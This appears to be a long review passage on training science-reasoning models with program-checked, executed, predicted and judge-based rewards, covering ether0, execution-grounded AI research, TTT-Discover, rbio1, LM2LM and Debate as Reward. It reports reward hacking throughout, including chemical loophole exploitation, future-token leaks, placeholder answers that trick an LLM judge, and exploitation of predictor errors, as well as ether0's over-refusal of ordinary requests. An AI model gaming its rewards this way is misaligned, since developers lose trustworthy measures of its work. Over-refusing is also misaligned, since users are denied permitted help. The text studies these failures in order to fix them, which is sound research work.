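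To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as clean or hacked. They used 180 of these to tune a panel of three LLM judges and kept the other 120 for a final test. The judges receive the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the majority decides. If one of the judge models wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the solution counts as hacked only if the other two both label it hacked. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time.

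The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam problems, including solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of these problems correctly, but only 38.0% both correctly and without a flag.

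Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. But the rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common. If 10% of solutions really used shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would flag about 21%. The panel must make fewer false alarms on easy problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of them, but the low rates for some models on harder problems could still be too high.

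It is also debatable what should count as a shortcut. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model must find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and finds six that multiply to the right value. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the check proves the answer is correct. Skipping the intended method may matter on an exam, but scientists normally guess a hypothesis and then test it. The real fault in the thallium solution is that the model never tested the rival salts.

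In another experiment, models were told not to use shortcuts and were allowed to decline to answer. Under the strictest of four prompts, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the strict prompt also discouraged the models from answering some problems they could solve without them.

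Ren and colleagues conjecture that final-answer rewards cause this behavior, but they have not tested it. The mechanism is plausible, because if a wrong answer and an admission of failure both earn 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. And because GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, it strongly reinforces a lucky guess on a hard problem. Helff and colleagues showed something like this on the train task. But flagged solutions became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 (49.5% to 37.0%) and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro (20.7% to 13.4%). In Claude Opus they fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. It's hard to say whether this counts against the conjecture without knowing how the companies' rewards changed.

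### ether0 and the chemistry checks

FutureHouse encountered the weaknesses of specification checks early. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how it trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or reaction written as text. The training set had 640,730 problems based on molecules that chemists had made. An output generally received a reward of 1 if its format was right and its answer passed the task's check, and 0 otherwise. In one early stage, a molecule with the right formula that missed the other requirements received 0.5.

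| Task | What the program checked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule with a given formula | Number of each kind of atom, plausible structure | Whether the molecule is useful or stable |
| Change a molecule's solubility | A learned model's prediction, plus limits on what may change | The real solubility |
| Plan a one-step synthesis | Ingredients are for sale, and a learned model predicts the right product | Whether the reaction works in a flask |
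| Identify a natural compound | Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the real one | The remaining differences |
| Choose the molecule with a given property | The choice matches a measurement | The reason for the choice |

Two of these checks rely on learned models, which make mistakes. The synthesis check uses a reaction predictor called Molecular Transformer. On ether0's own held-out reaction questions, the published version of that predictor was right 64.1% of the time and ether0 was right 70% of the time. So for synthesis planning, ether0 was trained with a checker that it could outperform on a closely related task.

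Narayanan and colleagues first tried to define a plausible molecule with hand-written rules, machine-learning models and scores such as QED, but ether0 learned to get around them during training. When a formula called for many oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, which contain two bonded oxygens. To raise predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogens. Both groups tend to make a molecule reactive and a poor drug candidate.

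The show notes for Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a podcast interview with White, who co-wrote the ether0 paper, give more details. At one point the disputed molecules contained six nitrogens, and then a paper in *Nature* showed that such compounds can exist under extreme conditions. Later, ether0 began adding nitrogen gas to its syntheses. Nitrogen is easy to buy and takes no part in the reaction, so it presumably met a requirement to use purchasable ingredients. The model then used acid-base steps that moved a single atom. White eventually built what the notes call a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds to close the loophole.

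A list of permitted parts worked as a test of whether a proposed molecule was plausible. To build the list, FutureHouse collected molecules that chemists had made and recorded every ring and every fragment, meaning an atom together with its neighbors up to two bonds away. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and fragments are on the list. The test therefore rejects any molecule with a new ring, even if a chemist could make it.

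Even then, ether0 overused nitro groups, which are common in real molecules but undesirable in drugs. Narayanan and colleagues removed answers containing them from most of the data they used to combine their specialist models. In the last 50 of the 434 steps of final training, they gave a bonus of 1 to correct answers free of nitro groups and several other unwanted features.

The reward in *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) did not check the model's reasoning beyond its basic format. *ether0* reports that the model invented words such as "reductamol" and mixed in other languages, and that its reasoning became more alien as training continued. When an LLM judge filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters between two stages, Cyrillic characters appeared in the next stage. Filtering out bad reasoning also raised test accuracy by a few percentage points, so in this case making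 the reasoning more readable did not reduce accuracy.

At its release, ether0 beat general-purpose models and four human experts, who could not look anything up, on the open-answer tasks. The evaluation used the same plausibility check as training, so the scores may not reflect errors that the check misses. *MolRGen* (2026) tested the model on a new benchmark and found that it refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, often describing ordinary requests as harmful. FutureHouse had trained it to refuse to design internationally controlled compounds, but it evidently learned to refuse many other requests as well.

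Later work in chemistry also uses rewards checked by a program. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* treats a QED threshold as a verifiable goal, although experience with ether0 suggests that QED needs a separate plausibility check. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* includes both plausibility and novelty in the reward and draws on about 45.6 million verified reactions.

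### Tightening the check

Testing the hypothesis on cases that the policy has not seen can make a verifier stricter. These tests are still needed when the trains are renamed. "Has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit the two trains, whatever their names, but a third train with only a green car would separate them. A model could also list the eastbound trains by full description instead of by name ("has a short red car and a long yellow one, or ..."). Renaming does not change the trains' properties, so that list would pass too, but it would probably fail on new trains.

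The number of hidden cases matters because the policy makes so many attempts during training. If half the hidden trains go east, a worthless rule that labels trains at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Over the 5.3 million outputs in R1-Zero's training, such rules would earn about 5,000 rewards by luck. With twenty hidden trains, they would earn about five. The hidden cases should also change during training, or the policy may gradually learn their answers from the rewards. Changing them is easy when a program generates the tasks, but in a real science held-back data runs out and new cases require an experiment.

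An invariance test needs no new data. It changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the hypothesis still holds. If a model explains the greenhouse results with "trays 1 to 30 grow taller", that hypothesis fails when the trays are renumbered, whereas "trays with warmer roots grow taller" still holds. Deciding which changes should not matter takes knowledge of the field. Renaming a train is harmless, but replacing carbon with nitrogen makes a different molecule. Hiding gene names would stop a model from recalling published results, but it would also remove background knowledge that a biologist would rightly use.

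Checking the method is harder. A program that looks for errors in individual steps is not enough, because a shortcut such as a search can be free of errors. When Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on correct answers, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts, and it flagged 53% of the genuine solutions for local slips. Their panel is better but still unreliable as a filter. Suppose 35 of 100 correct solutions are shortcuts. At the panel's error rates, a reward that required its approval would still reward about 14 shortcuts and reject about 11 of the 65 genuine solutions. Training would then favor whatever shortcuts the panel misses. Some of these are already known. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the initial auditor, a single LLM judge, accepted the claim. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was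 23² × 1867.

Requiring evidence that a program can recompute is safer, where possible. For the thallium salt, the reward could require the metal content of every candidate the model considered, and a program could confirm the figures of 81%, 87% and 77%. An invented number would then fail. The program still could not detect that the model had left out a plausible salt unless it had a list of candidates.

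## Running the experiment and rewarding the result

A research idea has no answer key, but a computer can sometimes carry it out. To test a proposed method for training language models, a program can write the code, train a model and measure the result, and that measurement can serve as the reward. Nobody then has to judge whether the idea sounds promising, which helps because ideas from language models often look convincing but disappoint when researchers try them.

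### From a sentence to a score

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an executor that takes an idea in plain language and returns a benchmark score. A language model reads the idea along with some existing code and writes ten candidate edits in parallel. If an edit doesn't fit the code, the model gets the error log and can revise the edit up to twice. The executor keeps the first edit that fits, a scheduler finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment.

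The executor works in two environments. In the pre-training environment, the ideas should speed up the training of a language model with 124 million parameters. Each run gets 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. In the post-training environment, the ideas should improve how well GRPO teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the run's highest validation accuracy within a fixed time, and the unmodified code reaches 48.0%. In both environments, an idea whose code fails receives a reward of 0.

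Execution doesn't rule out reward hacking. Several times during early development, ideas changed the small model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, so that future tokens leaked into the prediction. Such a leak lowers the loss without making the model better at predicting text. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings and wrote a function that makes the model predict one token at a time during the final validation. In the post-training environment, they moved the validation code to a separate file that the executor could not read or change.

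The score also depends on how well the executor programs. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, but when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42% did. Even a run that finishes can score an idea lower than it deserves. Claude-4.5-Sonnet suggested a bonus for answers that differ from others in their group, which Si and colleagues compare to a method in a recent paper. The idea scored 19.2%, far below the baseline. The reward is the same whether the idea is bad for this task or the code or settings were bad.

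### A better average, but no better best idea

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO on a single prompt per environment. They used groups of 256 ideas for post-training, with one GPU per idea, and groups of 128 for pre-training, with eight GPUs per idea. Each pre-training group occupied 1,024 GPUs at once. If every idea had used its full 25 minutes, the 68 rounds of the pre-training run would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours.

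In the post-training environment, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The average reward can rise like this without better ideas. Suppose every idea that runs scores 0.48, the same as the baseline. If 53% of ideas run, the average reward is 0.53 × 0.48, or 0.254. If 71% run, it is 0.341. That increase is nearly the whole reported gain, and here it comes entirely from writing ideas that are easier to program. The same applies to pre-training, where the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The baseline's loss of 3.255 earns a reward of 0.307, so the average would be 0.194 if 63% of ideas ran and matched the baseline, and 0.246 if 80% did. Si and colleagues describe this change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those numbers are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which include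 zeros for failed runs.

The policy's behavior fits this explanation. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning ran less often than ideas that followed short reasoning, probably because they were more complex. The reasoning then became much shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1's grew longer. In pre-training, the policy also showed *diversity collapse*, meaning that it converged on a few safe outputs. It favored two simple changes, replacing a normalization step with an older version and averaging the model's parameters over recent checkpoints. These two changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

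The shape of the reward probably contributed. The best pre-training idea that Si and colleagues found by other means had a loss of 3.141, which would give a reward of 0.318. Going from a crash to the baseline therefore raises the reward by 0.307, about 27 times the 0.011 gained by going from the baseline to that idea. Adding a constant to every reward would not help, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Narrowing the gap between the rewards for a failed run and an ordinary one would make complicated ideas less risky, but it would also weaken the pressure to propose ideas that can run at all.

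Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment. They put randomly chosen ideas from the previous round into the prompt, added a reward of up to 0.3 for length, and penalized word overlap with the previous round's ideas. The length reward kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. With the overlap penalty, ideas did not become more alike and the reward rose, but not markedly faster than before. They stopped all three runs early, so a benefit might have appeared later.

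### Why discovery needs the maximum

A model that answers users' questions should be good on average, because each user sees one answer, but a researcher looking for a better training method can discard 255 failed ideas if the 256th works. Suppose a risky kind of idea runs successfully one time in five, scoring 0.69 when it does and zero when it fails. Its expected reward is 0.14, so training to maximize average reward will teach the model to stop proposing such ideas and to propose a safe one that always scores 0.48. But a batch of 256 risky ideas would include about 51 that beat the safe one.

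Si and colleagues also used their executor for evolutionary search, which keeps the best results without changing any model's parameters. In each round, they showed a language model some earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. They also asked for entirely new ideas, which made up half of the batch at first and a smaller share later. Within ten rounds, the best post-training accuracy reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. In pre-training, the best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

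This doesn't prove that search is better than reinforcement learning, because the search used Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, which are all stronger than Qwen3-30B. The 69.4% is also the best score among about 500 ideas, measured on the same validation set that guided the search, so some of it may be luck. Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached it in the second round with a simpler training objective and carefully tuned settings, then stopped improving. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other datasets or larger models.

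### Objectives built for the maximum

Reinforcement learning can also aim at the best output. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a policy on a single problem and keep only the best solution it finds. Their method, TTT-Discover, replaces the average reward with an *entropic objective*. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it for a given starting point, the objective is

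$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly high rewards count. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it becomes the maximum. Apart from a KL penalty, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} - 1$$

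Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. They therefore choose $\beta$ separately for each group, so that the weights are about as concentrated as they would be if half the outputs shared all the weight equally.

Take eight ideas from a post-training environment like the one above. Four crash, three match the baseline at 0.48, and one reaches 0.60. The rule gives a $\beta$ of about 7.6. Without the KL penalty and a small correction that TTT-Discover applies within groups, the advantages are:

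| Outcome | Reward | GRPO advantage | Entropic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes (four ideas) | 0 | −0.99 | −0.96 |
| Matches the baseline (three ideas) | 0.48 | +0.87 | +0.43 |
| Beats the baseline (one idea) | 0.60 | +1.34 | +2.55 |

Compared with the three ordinary ideas combined, the best idea gets about half as much weight in the training update under GRPO and about twice as much under the entropic objective.

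TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It favors those that have led to a very good solution, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two parts separately on one task, which was to write a fast GPU program (a kernel) for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. The reward was inversely proportional to the program's running time, or 0 if its results were wrong.

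| Training objective | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, constant $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Without reuse, the choice of objective made almost no difference. With reuse, training on the average reward was barely better than no training, while the entropic objective cut the time by about 40%. These results are from single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that further tuning might help the weaker versions. Still, the results may help explain why putting random earlier ideas in the prompt did little for Si and colleagues, who didn't select the promising ones or change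 the objective.

TTT-Discover set several records at the time, using the open model gpt-oss-120b at about $500 per problem. One was for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread. The method lowered the best known upper bound on the problem's constant from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Sampling 25,600 solutions from the model without further training reached 0.380906, more than a third of that improvement. The method set no record on a second inequality from the same area of mathematics, only matched the best known results in packing circles, and did not significantly beat the best human program on another kernel task.

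In biology, TTT-Discover improved an algorithm that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, the benchmark score rose from 0.64 to 0.71, though an evolutionary search with the same model reached 0.70. Part of the new algorithm directly optimizes the benchmark's metric. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores in this field may not lead to new biological insights.

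An objective that targets the maximum reward can itself reduce diversity. *CURIO* (2026) points out that a large $\beta$ may reduce exploration of promising directions that currently score low, and adds a curiosity bonus to the reward. The entropic objective also needs graded rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it on programs and mathematical constructions rather than research ideas in prose, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the collapse that Si and colleagues saw.

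### Execution rewards in physics

Other fields can use execution rewards when the experiment is a computation. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has models analyze particle-collision data and maps a physics measure, such as the statistical significance of a discovery, to a reward between 0 and 1. Crashed, invalid and late submissions receive 0. The reward levels off toward the top, so a large improvement on an already good analysis may add little reward, as with the reciprocal of the loss.

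BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) reports a larger effort, which trained GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, as an agent on research tasks written by physicists. BenchFlow describes the work as applying to science a method already common for coding agents, with programmatic tests as the reward. This suggests that programs, not LLM judges, graded the training tasks. Such tests can check a computed quantity but probably not the argument around it. BenchFlow's benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), is stricter because an agent must pass every programmatic test and also satisfy the essential items of a rubric written by experts. Together, the tests and rubric assess whether the work is correct and publishable.

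Feynman-0 Flash passed 4 of the 56 tasks in *FrontierPhysics*, or 7.1%, compared with 1.5% for the model it started from. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers several sciences, it scored 10.0% against 4.8%. Both baseline scores come from Artificial Analysis, a separate organization. Its Terminal-Bench-Science runs used different agent software and a time limit of 8 hours instead of 24, so training may not account for the whole difference. BenchFlow also ran the original model under its own conditions, and five of the six tasks that only the trained model solved in that comparison were outside physics. This is modest evidence that the training taught the model something general about doing research on a computer.

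### Replacing the experiment with a prediction

Most experiments are too slow or expensive to run for every reward, even in AI research. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* estimates that a modest training run would need rewards for 25,600 proposals. At 45 GPU-hours each, that comes to about 1.15 million GPU-hours, or over $16 million.

A developer can instead train a model to predict the experiment's result and use the prediction as the reward. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues call this *soft verification* in *rbio1*. They train a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions such as whether reducing gene A's activity in a given cell line will change gene B's activity. A small neural network learns from experiments on three cell lines and predicts the results for a fourth, and its predicted probability becomes the reward. If the network predicts a change with probability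 0.8, answering "yes" earns 0.8 and "no" presumably earns 0.2.

On the fourth cell line, policies trained this way performed about as well as policies trained on real results from the other three lines, identifying more of the real effects with a similar rate of correct negatives. The method only partly reduces the need for experiments, because the network itself had to learn from them, but the policy needed no new experiments on the cell line it was learning about.

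Istrate and colleagues also rewarded the policy for giving a high probability to known facts about genes from the Gene Ontology database. With this reward alone, the policy found more real effects but also raised more false alarms. Training on this reward first and on experimental results second worked better than the reverse, apparently because the experimental results corrected the false alarms.

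The policy gets the highest reward by agreeing with the network, even where the network is wrong. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, a near-even prediction (0.55 against 0.45) can train the policy as strongly as a confident one (0.95 against 0.05), unless the developer removes that division.

Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, which describes the same project, acknowledges that soft rewards can produce an inaccurate model. To check for this, the team tested rBio against baseline language models, and it did better. That shows the training was useful overall, but a model could beat those baselines and still have copied many of the predictor's mistakes. A more direct test would use questions where the predictor and the experiment disagree.

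### How a policy finds the predictor's errors

In *rbio1*, the developer chooses the questions, so the policy can only copy the predictor's errors. A policy that writes its own proposals can also learn to produce the kinds that the predictor overrates. Even random errors inflate the top rating. If eight proposals are all worthless and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated proposal will have a predicted gain of about 1.4 on average, all of it error. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rounds, but a consistent error persists because the policy can keep proposing whatever triggers it.

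*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* shows this happening. Its method, LM2LM, uses GPT-6-sol as the predictor, which estimates from the records of 100 real experiments how much each new proposal would lower a model's loss. One proposed change to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's parameters, made a family of small models called NanoChat worse. Its measured effect was −1.46 on the reward scale, but the predictor estimated between +0.7 and +1.25. When the records stayed fixed, that change grew from 30% to 79% of the policy's NanoChat proposals by step 64.

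The predictor's general accuracy also fell. It ranked pairs of the policy's proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% of the time by step 128, which is worse than guessing. The predictor had not changed, but training had filled the pool with proposals that the predictor overrated, so the reward was by then pushing the policy toward worse ones.

LM2LM counters this by pausing training three times, running some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and adding the measured results to the predictor's records. This took about 100 additional experiments. After the first pause, the bad optimizer change fell to 8% of NanoChat proposals. With a fourth pause later, the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. As further safeguards, the reward caps extreme predictions, ranks repeated proposals below every valid one, and gives a bonus for approaches that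 are rare within the group.

The final test used real experiments on training tasks that the policy had not seen. On conventional language models, the policy's proposals produced an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.2 when GPT-6-sol wrote the proposals itself and could consult 300 records. Without training or records, the policy's proposals had made models worse by 7.9 on average. The gain from the best of four proposals also rose, from 11.4 to 23.4. This is more encouraging than the result from Si and colleagues, who found that the maximum stayed flat, but the best of four is much easier to improve than the best of 128, and 39% of the trained policy's proposals still made models worse.

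The choice of experiments used to correct the predictor also matters. With 200 real experiments in total, choosing the top-rated proposals for the additional runs led to an average gain of 17.1. Choosing at random from the policy's valid proposals led to only 10.8, less than the 14.8 from adding 100 random records before training, with no later updates. Training is about to reinforce the top-rated proposals, so errors in their ratings do the most damage. A laboratory could use the same approach if the developers are willing to pause training while the seedlings grow, since it can run three batches of experiments even if it can't supply thousands of rewards.

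## Rewarding agreement with published research

Getting rewards from published papers takes less work than running new experiments because other people have already done the research. A developer hides a paper's contribution, gives the policy the problem or the earlier work behind it, and rewards the policy for arriving at the same contribution. This provides almost as many training examples as there are published papers. The hidden contribution is also likely to be reasonable, since a team thought it worth pursuing and, for conference papers, reviewers accepted it.

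Three papers from 2026 reward a model for agreeing with published research, each in a different way. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a paper's insight from two of the earlier papers it built on. *MoRI* (Gu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards both reasoning that makes a published paper's method easier to predict and similarity to that method. In *Debate as Reward*, a panel of language models debates whether the policy's idea matches the paper's and returns a yes or a no.

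### Hiding the answer

Suppose the hidden paper confirmed the grower's idea that heating the soil instead of the air saves fuel. The question "How can a greenhouse grow the same crop with less fuel?" states only the problem. "How can warmer roots cut a greenhouse's fuel use?" also contains most of the answer, so a policy could earn the reward just by expanding the question.

*Debate as Reward* draws on papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, with NeurIPS papers making up most of the training set. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question for each ICLR paper from its title and abstract, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same for the NeurIPS papers. Both models had the same instructions, which called for questions ideally under 20 words and forbade any hint of the paper's technique, type of input or findings. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire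 new research, has similar rules and also bans terms that the paper introduced.

Even a question that follows such rules can narrow the search. The sample question in the *Debate as Reward* instructions comes from a paper on a neural network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The question is how to predict binding strength more efficiently "without hand-engineered features". That phrase reflects the problem described in the abstract, but it also points toward a method that learns its own features, as the network does.

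He-Yueya and colleagues give the policy summaries of two "parent" papers and no question. To produce the target, a Gemini model reads a later paper, picks two cited papers whose ideas that paper combined, and explains the combination. A second model then rewrites the explanation so that it no longer mentions the later paper. The choice of parents reveals part of the answer. A model given one paper on root temperature and another on heat loss through greenhouse glass is a fairly short step from proposing to heat the soil, and the hard part may have been connecting those two papers out of thousands. He-Yueya and colleagues treat the choice of parents as a separate problem, so their score measures how well a model combines two ideas already known to combine well.

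The target may also be a minor point, because their prompt accepts a technique or design choice that was not the paper's main insight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) selects earlier work more strictly. Its prompt asks for five to seven papers and excludes any the authors probably did not need. For each one, the model must name the specific method or finding that carried over and check that no more recent paper was the direct source.

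Gu and colleagues give their policy the most help. They provide the topic, the background, the main references and, during reinforcement learning, the paper's own motivation, which they define to include the high-level direction of the solution as well as the gap in earlier work. After training, the model has to write its own motivation first instead.

### Three ways to score agreement

| | GIANTS-4B | MoRI model | Debate-trained model |
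|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Summaries of two parent papers | Background, references and motivation | One short question |
| Hidden target | An insight that combines the parents | The method section | The abstract |
| Scorer | One LLM judge | Token probabilities and text embeddings | Three LLM agents |
| Reward | 1 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Examples for reinforcement learning | 10,335 | About 2,000 | 2,476 |

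The GIANTS reward is the simplest:

$$r(\hat{y}) = \text{similarity}(\hat{y}, y^*)$$

$\hat{y}$ is the policy's insight, $y^*$ is the real one, and an LLM judge scores their similarity. A score of 5 or 6 means partial overlap that misses at least one core mechanism, and 7 or 8 means a strong match with minor differences. For the greenhouse paper, a proposal to run warm pipes under the soil might get an 8. A proposal to draw a curtain over the crop at night might get a 3, even if it would save a lot of fuel.

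He-Yueya and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 400 steps on papers about language processing, then tested it on 7,504 later papers from many fields, using a different judge from the one used in training. The average similarity rose from 4.75 to 5.97. Training it instead to imitate the real insights, with reasoning written by a stronger model, raised the score only to 5.05, and the much larger gemini-3-pro scored 4.43. The improvement probably doesn't just reflect the judge's preferences, because when two PhD students scored 30 pairs of insights, the trained model's insight was closer to the real one in 89.7% of the pairs that weren't ties. Still, at an average of 5.97, a typical output misses some core part of the real insight.

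Gu and colleagues combine two measures. *Information gain* asks whether the policy's reasoning makes the real method less surprising. For each token $y^*_t$ of the real method section, the gain is

$$g_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(y^*_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(y^*_t)}$$

where $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability that the policy gives the token once it has written its reasoning, and $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, without the reasoning. Both models also see the background, the motivation and the method section up to that token. If the reasoning raises a technical term's probability from 2% to 8%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The reward averages the gain over only the quarter of tokens that the earlier model was least certain about, which leaves out stock phrases such as "we propose to".

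The other measure is *contrastive similarity*:

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \cos(E(\hat{y}), E(y^*)) - \cos(E(x \oplus m), E(y^*))$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the policy's method, $E$ turns a text into an embedding, and $x \oplus m$ is the prompt, which joins the background $x$ and the motivation $m$. Subtracting the prompt's own similarity means a policy gains nothing by restating the background.

A step function converts each measure into a score of 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The cut-offs are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for information gain, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for similarity. The reward is 0.3 times the information gain score plus 0.7 times the similarity score. For example, an average information gain of 1.39 scores 0.5 and a similarity gain of 0.06 scores 0.8, so the reward is 0.15 + 0.56, or 0.71. If the reasoning is shorter than a target length, the reward is multiplied by a factor below 1. At half the target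 length, the factor is 0.75 and the reward falls to 0.53.

The two subtracted terms affect training only because the step function has fixed cut-offs. Both terms depend only on the prompt and the real paper, so they are the same for all 16 outputs in a group. Without the step function, GRPO would cancel them.

An LLM judge rated the resulting methods from 1 to 5 for novelty, rigor and feasibility on 83 held-out papers. The trained model averaged 3.19, compared with 2.99 for a model trained by imitation alone and 3.58 for the methods in the real papers. In shorter runs of 100 steps, the mixed reward scored 3.15 and similarity alone scored 3.05, a difference that could be noise given so few papers and no error bars. Information gain alone scored only 2.51. Its reward rose at first, but then the reasoning grew uncontrollably and turned into gibberish.

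In *Debate as Reward*, the judge is three copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Two act as analysts, who each list the core elements of the paper's method, compare them with the policy's idea and respond to each other. The third, an evaluator, reads the debate and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. All three ignore datasets and test results. In one case, the paper proposed using normalizing flows, a way to build flexible probability distributions, to estimate how much information two variables share. The policy's idea was the same but lacked the paper's theoretical guarantee and main application. One analyst first argued for rejecting the idea, then agreed with the other that the missing parts were secondary, and the evaluator returned 1.

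### How the policy got the judge to do the work

This judge's prompt went through more than 50 versions, partly because the policy kept learning ways around it. Some of these workarounds were familiar, such as writing very long or vague ideas. A more unusual one was to write a placeholder instead of an idea, such as "... the answer part ..." or "... your answer here ...".

The judge had both the research question and the real abstract in its prompt. When the idea was missing, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning, where it could draw on the abstract. It then compared its own text with the abstract, found a close match, and gave the policy a reward of 1.

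The average reward stayed near zero until about the sixth pass through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the problem by reading outputs that had earned a 1, since the reward curve looked like that of a model that had learned the task.

The exploit was probably easy to find by chance. The policy's published prompt includes a template with a bracketed instruction where the idea should go, so a model that copies the template without filling it in has almost produced the exploit. Nearly every real attempt scored 0, so a single rewarded placeholder would have been the only output in its group that training reinforced. The published settings also include no KL penalty.

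The researchers fixed this by changing the judge. If the analysts find only a placeholder, the final instructions tell them to end the discussion and not invent an idea. This works only if the analysts follow the instructions. A more reliable fix might be to have one model list the methods in the policy's text before any model is given the abstract, so that the judge has nothing to copy from.

The GIANTS judge is also given the real insight and produces reasoning before its score, so the same trick could work on it. Using a different judge at test time wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, because that judge is given the same two texts. The human ratings are better protection, since a person would notice an empty answer.

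### What a precision of 1.00 can rule out

To choose among judges, *Debate as Reward* uses 177 sets, each with a question, an abstract and a generated idea, including some from hacked runs. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether each set was a match. A judge's *precision*, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, was 0.85 for a single call to the model, 0.906 for a single analyst and 1.00 for the final panel.

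The final panel's precision of 1.00 is based on about 17 positive verdicts, a number we can estimate from its accuracy and recall. Its accuracy was 0.78, so it got about 39 of the 177 sets wrong. Since it accepted no false matches, all 39 were real matches that it rejected. Its recall, the share of real matches that it accepted, was 0.30, so those 39 make up 70% of the real matches. That gives about 56 real matches, of which the panel accepted about 17.

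Getting all 17 positive verdicts right is weak evidence that a judge has perfect precision. At 95% confidence, it rules out only error rates above about 16% among positive verdicts. A judge with a true precision of 0.85, the figure for the single call, would get all 17 right about 6% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.906 would do so about 19% of the time.

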